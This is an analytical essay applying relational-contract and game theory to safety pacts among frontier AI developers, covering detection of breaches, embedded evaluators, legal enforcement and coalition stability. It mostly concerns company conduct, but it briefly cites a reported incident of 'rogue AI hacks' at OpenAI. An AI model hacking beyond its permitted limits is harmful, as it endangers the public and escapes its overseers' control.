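A known last date would ruin the agreement. If both laboratories know that the tenth period is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in it, so both will. Then nothing they do in the ninth period can affect the tenth, so they cheat in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so they cheat from the start.

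The contest among AI developers has no fixed end date, but it could end. One developer might build a system so far ahead that nothing the others did afterwards would affect that developer. A government might also take over a laboratory, a form of expropriation, which MacLeod and Malcomson list among the risks that make people discount the future.

The contest has a probability q of ending in each period, and we assume for now that the ending treats a laboratory the same whether or not it kept the pact. The next period counts only if the contest continues, so a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × (1 − q). This must be at least 0.6, so q can be at most one third.

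The pact can fail even if q is below a third today, because it also depends on what the laboratories expect q to be in later periods. Suppose both put q at 5% today and agree that it will be 40% in every period from 2029 on. The pact can't hold from 2029, regardless of what happened earlier, because 0.9 × 0.6 is 0.54, below the required 0.6. A laboratory that breaches in the last period of 2028 therefore loses nothing later, so the pact fails in that period too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier period. This happens because both laboratories agree on the date. If neither knows when q will rise, the pact can survive as long as a rise is unlikely in the next period.

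Slow detection makes the agreement even harder to sustain. Suppose the contest never ends, but A needs L periods to discover a breach. B then earns 16 for L periods before dropping to 6, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.6. With δ at 0.9, the agreement survives a four-period delay (0.9⁴ is about 0.66) but not a five-period one (0.9⁵ is about 0.59). In practice, detection is slow and the contest can also end, so the condition becomes (0.9 × (1 − q))^L ≥ 0.6.

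| Periods before A responds | Highest q at which the pact holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 2% |

A laboratory would not keep this pact if it expected a 5% chance per quarter of a decisive breakthrough and thought it could hide a breach for a year. Uncertain or mistaken detection makes the pact even harder to sustain.

The figures so far assume that the ending treats everyone alike. If breaking the pact instead improves B's chance of winning, D should include part of the prize. Increasing D from 16 to 30 raises the threshold for δ to about 0.83 and, with detection in one period, lowers the highest tolerable q from 33% to about 7%. At a D of 46, the threshold is 0.9, and the pact fails if there is any chance of an ending.

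If B keeps its lead after A discovers the breach, and goes on earning 12 while A races without catching up, B does better than under the pact both now and later. No discount factor can then sustain the agreement. A's threat to race deters B only while A can still catch up.

Recursive self-improvement plausibly raises q, and it makes each undetected period worth more than the one before. Suppose that B's extra gain from cheating is 6 in the first period, 12 in the second and 24 in the third. With a δ of 0.9 and no chance of an ending, A must discover the breach within two periods instead of four. This overstates how long A has, because it assumes that B's lead is worth nothing once A responds.

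Anthropic filed a registration statement for a public share sale (Form S-1) in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a statement to investors that the core business plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If so, a pact limiting such research would restrict the company where it expects the largest gains. Acceleration may also be hard to spot from inside. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic added in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. If a developer can miss its own acceleration, its rivals can hardly count on noticing it within two periods.

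Each laboratory also applies the condition using its own private estimates. Halac (2012) studies relational contracts in which the parties have incomplete information about the relationship's value, which is the normal case for AI developers. A laboratory that has just had a breakthrough knows that the relationship may end soon, while its partner still believes that both have years of cooperation to lose.

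### How states manage without an enforcer

States have always faced this problem. Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) point out in *Law for States* that no higher authority can make a government obey a treaty or a constitution. A supreme court has no army and depends on officials who could ignore its rulings. James Madison called constitutional limits "parchment barriers" unless the people in office had their own reasons to defend them, and he designed the separation of powers so that ambitious officials would check one another.

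Scholars disagree about how much law achieves under these conditions. Realists argue that much apparent compliance is coincidence. As Goldsmith and Levinson describe the view, many countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had neither an interest in nuclear weapons nor the means to build them. The same objection may also apply to counts of promises kept by AI developers. If a company already had a safety team in September 2026, the fact that it still has one on 31 December is no evidence that the White House Accord works.

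Institutionalists reply that treaties do change behaviour in situations like the two laboratories', where both sides gain from restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. A treaty can define what counts as cooperation, set up monitoring and link one issue to another. In the numerical example, A knows when to respond because cooperation is defined, and monitoring shortens L. If the pact were linked to a security-sharing arrangement worth 2 a period, which B would lose by racing, racing would be worth 4 instead of 6, and the threshold would drop from 0.6 to 0.5. A third group, the constructivists, think that taking part in a legal system gradually changes what states want. Engineers might similarly come to regard careful testing as part of doing the job properly, though that would take time.

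The record of treaties is only partly encouraging for agreements among AI developers. Neighbouring states expect to deal with each other in fifty years, so their q is close to zero, but AI developers may not expect to deal with each other in ten years.

Robert Scott and Paul Stephan, two law professors who apply contract theory to treaties, argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that adding coercive sanctions can crowd out self-enforcement between states. They cite studies of individual contracting that provide some evidence of this effect. In a fair number of cases, they think, the best design would limit coercive enforcement or leave it out. In their book *The Limits of Leviathan* (2006), they look for the areas of international law where formal enforcement promotes cooperation and where it does not.

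A regulator's fines could weaken a safety pact between laboratories A and B. If B tests carefully when it faces no penalty, A learns that B takes the pact seriously. Once a regulator fines careless testers, the same careful work may show only that B wants to avoid fines. B's managers may also begin to treat the fine as a price and ask whether careful testing is worth it.

The evidence for this is modest, since it comes from individuals, and Scott and Stephan concede that states decide differently, as companies presumably do too. They also say that some agreements work best with coercion. Guzman, however, argues in *Design of International Agreements* that leaving monitoring and dispute resolution out of an agreement makes its promises less credible, because those procedures identify and publicise violations. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since monitoring need not involve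 any penalty. An embedded evaluator who only reports would shorten L, and the only threat to B would be A's response. Crowding out also requires some existing goodwill, which two laboratories already close to racing may not have.

### How far courts reach

Courts still have a limited role in these agreements. A can't get a court to enforce a promise that B never made to it, but B can still get into legal trouble for what it tells the public.

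California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) goes furthest towards making developers' public safety promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can penalise them for failing to follow it or for making misleading statements about it. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to damage of more than $1 billion. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

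The penalties under California's law are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and whistleblowers who sue can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

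The Act also lets a developer rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. B would not need A's consent, as it would to change the terms of a contract.

Older and broader laws may matter more. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway, filing the case on 16 November in the state's Superior Court in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)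 says the suit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

The lawsuit is only weeks old, but the investigation before it shows that a state can support a pact with a power rivals lack, the power to demand documents. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. If an attorney general discovers a breach and makes it public, A learns of it too, and L gets shorter even if the state never wins its case.

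Securities law covers what a company tells investors. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research, which the company meets if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Zinner compared the wording in three versions of the company's S-1. On 26 October, Anthropic said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later, it said that it might "imminently meet" it. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

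If a statement in a registration document turns out to be materially false or misleading once the shares are on sale, buyers can sue for their losses, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case. But a statement about expectations is hard to prove false. Zinner notes that outsiders have too little of Anthropic's forecasting evidence to assess it, and that the filing specifies neither the future models nor how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

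More importantly for a rival, the statement contains no promise to slow down. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plans for recording critical development work, improving security and testing alignment apply. The policy lists more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An investor could therefore win a case about the threshold without slowing any research.

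Anthropic's corporate form doesn't help a rival enforce a safety agreement either. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose. But Delaware law lets only stockholders with a large enough holding sue over that balance.

| Who could sue | Over what | What a win could bring |
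|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Breach of a state AI-safety law, deceptive claims or public nuisance | Penalties and court orders |
| Whistleblower | Violation of whistleblower protections | Injunction and attorneys' fees |
| Buyer of shares | Materially misleading offering document | Money for investment losses |
| Rival developer | False advertising that took away business | Damages, or an order to stop the claim |

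A rival comes closest to enforcing the agreement by suing for false advertising. US law allows such a suit when a company loses business because of a competitor's false claims, so if B wins customers by advertising tests it never ran, A may have a case. But B can comply with the judgment by withdrawing the claim, while A wanted an order making B run the tests, which lawyers call specific performance. The attorney general could ask a court to order some kind of safeguards, but A can't make the attorney general sue, choose what the attorney general asks for, or stop a settlement that suits the state better than it serves the agreement.

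These laws can still support a pact by giving developers more to lose from a breach. They also give B's lawyers a reason to keep its public promises vague, which makes it harder for A to tell when B has broken one.

### Is this still incomplete-contract theory?

Defenders of incomplete-contract theory have a good case that the lack of a court doesn't refute it, because relational contracts are already part of the theory. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, traces the core of relational contracting to game theorists of the late 1950s, well before Grossman and Hart, but economists have since joined the two lines of work. Baker and colleagues put Grossman and Hart's idea of ownership into a repeated relationship, and mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers whose important gaps the two sides filled with informal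 agreements. *Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (2002), by the same three economists, draws on detailed discussions with practitioners and emphasizes spillovers between firms instead of hold-up. That is closer to the position of AI developers, who affect each other mainly through what they build.

The theory still applies to these pacts without a court, but it predicts less. Models that assume a court can often predict what the parties will do. Game theorists have shown that, without one, sufficiently patient parties can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than racing, but they can also simply race. The relational branch of the theory can identify when a pact between two laboratories is possible, but which outcome they reach depends on what each believes about the other.

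The reply also assumes that the parties expect to need each other for long enough, because that expectation, rather than a court, sustains a relational contract. The assumption is reasonable for a carmaker and its union. But leading AI developers have publicly said that their research is speeding itself up, and by the arithmetic above, that is the belief that makes their promises to one another hardest to keep.

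## Detecting and punishing one defector among several developers

In a pact with two members, a breach is observable as soon as one sees the other commit it. With more members, it matters who has seen the breach and what they know about one another. Suppose four laboratories, A, B, X and Y, have promised to test new models thoroughly before release, and B tests carelessly.

A's visiting staff may be the only people who saw B's breach. A can tell X and Y, but because A competes with B, they have the same reason to doubt A's account as a judge would. If A retaliates by cutting back its own tests, X and Y see A break the pact for no apparent reason.

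All three rivals may know that B defected without realising that the others know too. Suppose a tester leaves B and tells a friend at each of the other laboratories. X would join a collective response but doesn't want to retaliate alone and look like the defector. Y reasons the same way, so B may escape punishment even though every rival knows what it did.

If the tester publishes the story instead, each rival learns that the others know about B, and that the others know that it knows. Game theorists call this common knowledge. It makes a joint response much easier to start, even though the rivals learn nothing new about B itself.

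An evaluator working inside B may be the only one to see the breach. The consequences for B then depend on what the evaluator is allowed to tell the other laboratories.

### What an evaluator sees and what rivals learn

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are in this position. They include a team from METR, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and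 October 2025.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But a rival laboratory can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This did not break a pact, since no pact limits how fast a developer may accelerate. But enforcing such a pact would require this kind of information, and those same developers would have to decide whether to punish Anthropic. Anthropic's reason is fair, because a pact meant to slow everyone down would defeat its purpose if enforcing it spread methods for going faster.

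Rivals also learn about a developer's progress late. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This became public in November, about three months after the August report.

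An evaluator also depends on the company for access. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Enforcing a pact that restricts computing power for capabilities work would require knowing that split. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the full report.

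Developers could partly address this by writing into the pact that the evaluator may always publish whether a member kept the agreed limit, whatever else that member redacts.

### How likely detection has to be

The payoffs per quarter are the same as before: C = 10 under the pact, D = 16 for a defector and P = 6 in a race, with δ = 0.9. Suppose B cheats secretly and the others discover it with probability p in each quarter it cheats. Assume for now that whoever finds out tells the rest and that they all race from the next quarter on.

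B gains D − C = 6 by cheating for one quarter. If the others catch it, B loses C − P = 4 in every later quarter, which is worth 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 36 today. The expected loss is therefore 36p, and B keeps the pact if 36p is at least 6. In general, the condition is

p ≥ (D − C)(1 − δ)/(δ(C − P)) = (6 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 4) = 1/6.

Planning to cheat until caught doesn't help B, because B faces the same gamble each quarter. At p = 1/6, that plan is worth exactly 100 to B, the same as keeping the pact forever. B would get away with cheating for six quarters on average, whereas a fixed delay of five quarters was already too long to deter it. The random delay deters B more than the fixed one because the others may catch B in the first quarter or two, and those early losses count for more than late ones.

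A one-in-six chance is a modest requirement, but it rises quickly if the contest between the laboratories may end.

| Chance per quarter that the contest ends | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 33% | 100% |

Whistleblowing is the most obvious way to reach these figures. If 50 employees know about a breach and each has a 0.4% chance per quarter of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%, which just meets the figure in the first row. With ten employees, it is only 4%. As AI takes over more of the research, the contest becomes more likely to end, and whistleblowing becomes less reliable because fewer people need to know about a breach.

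Most research on detection concerns agreements between governments, but many of the methods would also work between companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents. The vast majority of the methods they survey would need years of research and development first. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check for prohibited research. One is to station full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Another is to have several employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way.

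The probability of detection also depends on what the pact forbids. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models using less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer has to try them at scale, which is easier to notice. The chance of detecting a violation could plausibly reach one in six under a ban on large training runs, but probably not under a ban on developing and testing new algorithms, unless someone is watching from inside the company.

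### Punishment when nobody cheated

The analysis so far assumes that the other developers never mistake an innocent B for a guilty one, but real evidence is ambiguous. METR's best estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was a factor of 2, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If a pact had capped acceleration at 1.5, METR's eleven weeks inside the company would not have settled whether Anthropic was over the limit.

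Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels. Each firm has agreed to restrict its output but can't see what the others produce. It sees only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a threshold, then compete for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

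If the punishment is severe enough, no firm cheats. Weak demand still lowers the price now and then, and the firms then have to fight a price war even though each can work out that nobody cheated. They can't skip the price war, because a firm that expected them to skip it would cheat and blame weak demand.

Suppose that an alarm wrongly goes off in 5% of quarters when all the laboratories keep their pact, and that every alarm starts a permanent race. The pact then lasts five years on average, and its value to each laboratory falls from 100 to about 88. The threat of a race also deters B less, because B has less to lose and may lose it even if it complies. The alarm must now go off at least 29% of the time when B cheats, instead of 17%, to deter B from cheating.

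Shorter punishments help. If the alarm detects cheating half the time, the laboratories can deter B by racing for six quarters and then returning to the pact, which keeps the pact's value at about 93. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* instead uses punishments that follow a failure only with some probability. In the same example, starting a permanent race after a random 45% of alarms would also deter B. More noise or a larger gain from cheating still lowers what the players can achieve.

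In some game-theoretic models, a firm must punish a rival that it believes is innocent, but a laboratory's leaders would find such a punishment hard to explain to their staff. They would probably investigate first and, if they found nothing, do nothing. That would be reasonable in each case, but everyone would learn that a breach goes unpunished if it leaves no clear evidence.

### When members tell one another

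The one-in-six condition assumed that any laboratory that catches B tells the others. Suppose that A, X and Y each have an independent chance of catching B. If they share what they learn, each needs only a 6% chance per quarter, because together that gives a one-in-six chance that at least one of them catches B. If they don't share, and each can inflict only a third of the total harm on B, each needs a 17% chance per quarter.

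*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) gives the best-known historical example. Eleventh-century Maghribi merchants employed overseas agents who could easily have cheated them. In Greif's account, the merchants formed a coalition and shared information about agents' conduct, so an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of all of them.

Historians dispute whether this coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows that the coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce their agreements. They accept that some traders had trusted associates who helped with informal enforcement. Greif replied in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. The logic of the mechanism doesn't depend on who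 is right, but the dispute is a reason for caution in citing the Maghribis as proof that merchants managed without courts.

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) works out how much information a community needs to sustain cooperation when its members keep changing partners. Even if each member knows only what has happened to itself, the community can sustain cooperation through contagion. As Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe it, a player who meets a defector defects against everyone from then on, which spreads the news that somebody has defected.

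Contagion would be a disaster among laboratories. Suppose A sees B testing carelessly and cuts its own tests. X notices A's cuts and does the same, and then Y follows X. Within a year nobody tests properly. Every lab knows that someone cheated, but some don't know who did it first, and Y may sincerely believe it was X.

Kandori's other result is more useful here. A community can achieve any outcome that benefits all its members if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and someone updates the labels systematically. An evaluator could supply the label by publishing each quarter whether a laboratory is in good standing. X and Y could act on this label without Anthropic's training data, and because it is public, each would know that the other had seen it.

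METR has already done part of this job. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided what non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. An evaluator with access to several developers can also judge them by the same standard, which the developers can't do when each measures itself on private data.

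Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that threats of exclusion or punishment work well in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, while larger and less informed groups can rely on contagion. The frontier developers are a small group, but they observe one another's conduct about as poorly as strangers in a large group do.

Jonathan Levin's 2002 paper on multilateral contracts adds a reason to make promises to a whole group. In the paper, a firm makes promises to its entire workforce, and if it breaks its word to one worker, the others stop trusting it too. Suppose that B has promised incident reports to A, X and Y. The report to A costs B 5, but B's future dealings with A are worth only 3. The reports to X and Y cost 2 each, and those relationships are worth 4 each. With three separate agreements, B would break its promise to A. If all three respond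 to any breach, B can save at most 9 by breaking its promises and would lose 11, so it keeps them all. Pooling works here only because the surplus of 4 from B's dealings with X and Y exceeds the shortfall of 2 with A. X and Y must also find out if A doesn't receive its report.

### Whether the others would carry out the threat

Suppose everyone knows B has broken the pact and is still earning 16. If A, X and Y stay in the pact, they earn 8 each. If they race, all four earn 6. Each loyal laboratory would lose 2 a quarter by punishing B, so they tolerate the cheating. B foresees this and cheats, even though the others are certain to notice. In the two-laboratory example, the threat to punish was easier to believe because a laboratory that held back alone earned only 2.

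Racing is also a disproportionate response to the breach. The four developers earn a total of 40 a quarter when they all keep the pact. B's breach shifts 6 of that to B without changing the total, while a race reduces the total to 24.

The loyal laboratories might race for a while in the hope that B gives in and returns to the pact. With δ at 0.9, they gain from this only if B gives in within six quarters. But B would rather race for up to eight quarters and then go back to earning 16 than return to the pact at once and earn 10. If both sides know these numbers, the loyal laboratories have little reason to start racing.

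If a second laboratory also defected and the remaining two earned only 5 each, those two would prefer to race. The pact might therefore survive with exactly one defector, and every member would prefer to be the defector.

A better punishment would hurt B and nobody else. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways laboratories can work together, including joint testing, sharing information about safety incidents and methods, and pooling computing power. Six large companies already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead recommends cooperation because it makes AI safer, but members could also withhold its benefits from a defector. This threat is more credible than a threat to race, because carrying it out would do the others little harm.

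The benefits would have to be large, though. If the others permanently withhold something worth s a quarter to B but otherwise keep the pact, B can keep cheating and earn 16 − s. To deter B, s must be at least 6.7 even if they catch it in the first quarter, and at least 7.3 if they have only a 50% chance of catching it each quarter. The second figure is about 75% of what a loyal laboratory earns. Shared computing power might conceivably be worth that much to a small developer, but incident reports would not be worth that much to anyone.

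Withholding safety information also makes B more dangerous, and B has just shown that it tests carelessly. The other developers would be wiser to keep warning B about newly discovered dangers and to withhold things with more commercial value. A joint refusal to deal with a competitor may also create antitrust problems.

Publicizing B's breach harms the loyal laboratories even less. Customers might leave B, recruits might go elsewhere, and a regulator might open an investigation. An accusation from A would look like marketing, so publicity, too, works best when an independent evaluator finds the breach. The size of the penalty is hard to predict. Many customers care more about price and performance than about how a developer tests its models for biological-weapons risks, so publicity might do little unless it prompts a government to act.

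### Asking three laboratories what they know

Sometimes all the laboratories know about a breach but nobody can prove it. A message game, which rewards them for telling the truth, might then make an investigation unnecessary.

Eric Maskin's *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999) explains why the number of informed parties matters. Suppose a referee asks A and B whether B tested carefully. A says no and B says yes. One of them is lying, but the referee can't tell which. If a third party, X, also knows the answer, the referee can accept the majority's answer and fine whoever disagrees. None of the three then gains by lying as long as the other two tell the truth.

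A simple majority vote would also allow all the developers to lie, since none wants to be the only dissenter. Maskin's solution lets a lone dissenter choose an alternative that it would want only if the others were lying. This works only if the disputed fact still affects what at least one developer wants.

John Moore and Rafael Repullo's *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988) describes a procedure in which the parties speak in turn. It could be adapted to a safety pact by having developer B report that it tested carefully and letting developer A challenge the report. If A did, B would pay a fine of 10 and the referee would offer B a bet. B would receive 5 now but pay 100 if outside testers found a dangerous ability in its model within a year. Suppose the chance of such a finding is 2% after careful testing and 10% after careless testing. B would then expect to gain 3 from the bet if it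 had tested carefully and to lose 5 if it hadn't, so it would accept only if its report was true.

If B declines, A receives B's fine. If B accepts, A must also pay 10. A therefore challenges only false reports. If the penalty for confessing is 8, a careless B prefers to confess. That penalty is more than the 6 B gained by cheating, so B would have done better to test properly.

B doesn't get its fine back even if it accepts the bet. If it did, a careless B would also accept, losing 5 on the bet to recover 10. So after an unfounded challenge, the referee holds 20 that can't go to either A or B. If they were the only two members, they would want to cancel the fines and keep the money, but with a third member, X, the money can go to X.

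But X then profits from unfounded challenges. It could secretly offer A 12 to challenge an honest B. A and B would each pay a fine of 10, leaving A 2 ahead and X with 8 of the 20 it collected. The laboratories could also all agree to call one another careful, which might appeal to companies that want to keep regulators away. Neither message game works if the players can make side deals like these and trust one another to keep them.

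B could also refuse to pay the fines. Each laboratory could leave a deposit with a bank beforehand, but the bank's instructions would be a contract, and B could dispute them. A court might not need to know anything about how B tested its model, but it would still have to make the bank pay.

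## Who joins, who stays outside and who bears the harm

Threats and message games work only on developers that have joined a pact. A developer that never joined breaks no promise by racing, so the members have no breach to punish. Incomplete-contract theory is of little help here because it takes the parties as given. Grossman and Hart start with two firms that already want to deal with each other, and count only those firms' gains from the deal.

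The effect of a safety pact depends on how many of the developers able to build dangerous models sign it. Most of the people it is supposed to protect, such as the potential victims of an engineered virus, will never be party to it.

### Why most developers would stay out

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Employees of frontier companies similarly wrote, in a statement with 1,224 signatures, that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to help develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

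Economists have studied this problem most closely in environmental treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, points out that nobody can force a country to join such a treaty, and that if all the others cooperate, a country does even better by free-riding.

A simplified example shows how this limits membership. Suppose six developers can each hold back their riskiest work. Each one that does so gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the six, including itself. No developer would do this alone, because it would lose 1.5 overall.

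| Members holding back | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | no outsiders |

A pact is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. In a pact of three, each member gets 0.5. If one leaves, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop and everyone gets 0. Each member therefore prefers to stay. An outsider stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1.5, so the pact of three is stable. A pact of four is unstable because if one member leaves, the other three continue and the departing member's payoff rises from 1.5 to 3.

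Together the six developers earn 10.5 when three join the agreement and would earn 21 if all six held back. The example doesn't determine which three join. Every developer would rather be an outsider, so all six may wait for somebody else to join first.

The stable size is the smallest number of members who are better off holding back together, which here is three, the first whole number above 2.5. It doesn't depend on how many developers there are. With sixty developers, the stable pact would still have three members, although each developer would earn 57.5 if all of them held back. Barrett reaches a similar conclusion in two different models, one of them a repeated game with punishments that survive renegotiation. He finds that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little better than no treaty.

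Lowering the cost of restraint has a limited benefit because it can also shrink the stable pact. If the cost falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the pact shrinks to two members and achieves a third of the possible gain. If the cost rises to 4.5, five members join and achieve five sixths of a much smaller possible gain. Below a cost of 1, every developer holds back without a pact because its own benefit covers the cost. This may partly explain why six companies could sign the White House Accord so readily.

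The example leaves out that AI developers that hold back may lose customers to outsiders, who can spend the extra revenue on the work that the members gave up. Suppose this reduces the benefit of each member's restraint from 1 to 0.4 whenever anyone stays outside. Even five members would then earn only 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each, so no partial pact is worth keeping. A pact of all six still gives each developer 3.5, and it is stable because a single departure would end it. But the pact can't form if even one developer refuses to join or is unable to.

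Outsiders can already take customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. That may be true among members, but they would keep their advantage over outsiders only if the outsiders were too far behind to win members' customers.

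### How long members could ignore outsiders

The best public evidence on outsiders comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using other measures, put the gap at about four months in September.

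The members start with a lead of g months, measured in progress at the old speed. If they slow to a fraction s of that speed while outsiders continue at full speed, the outsiders catch up after g/(1 − s) months.

| Members' speed | Months until a developer 3 months behind draws level | Months until a developer 6 months behind draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 | 6 |
| Half | 6 | 12 |
| Three quarters | 12 | 24 |

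If members slow down while outsiders continue at full speed, the total delay by the time outsiders catch up equals the members' original lead, whatever speed they choose. A gentle slowdown can give members a year or two before that happens, but it also delays progress less each month. With a three-month lead, members would be caught after six months at half speed or twelve months at three-quarter speed, having given up three months of progress in either case. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. On these assumptions, a pact without Kimi's developer would add about three months.

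The true figure could be higher. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders might also slow down when the leaders do, and Amodei writes that being ahead accelerates the field. If outsiders fell to three-quarter speed while members worked at half speed, outsiders would take a year to catch up and the members would gain six months of delay.

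Other evidence points to a lower figure. Mozilla reports that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months even without a pact, though Mozilla also says that the gap resets with every release cycle. Customers may leave well before outsiders catch up. Mozilla found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on a capability index at 30% of the price.

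### Getting the others to join

In theory, the simplest remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which nobody has to hold back until all six developers have signed. If the clause holds, a developer that refuses gets 0 instead of 5, so it signs. But if five sign and the sixth still refuses, the five can earn 2.5 each by going ahead without it and nothing by insisting on the clause, so they waive it. A developer that foresees this renegotiation has no reason to sign. The clause is credible only when a partial pact would be worthless to its members, for example because too much business would move to outsiders.

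Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies such offers in a general model where one party, the principal, offers contracts to many others, and each one's earnings depend on what the rest sign. An all-or-nothing offer can produce the best outcome for the group because every signature is decisive. Segal shows that with many parties, a little noise is enough to undermine it. If each of six developers has a 5% chance of failing to sign for an unrelated reason, such as a change of chief executive, a unanimous pact fails 26% of the time. With sixty developers, it fails 95% of the time. Requiring only five of the six to sign would make the pact less fragile, but each developer would then want to be the one that doesn't sign.

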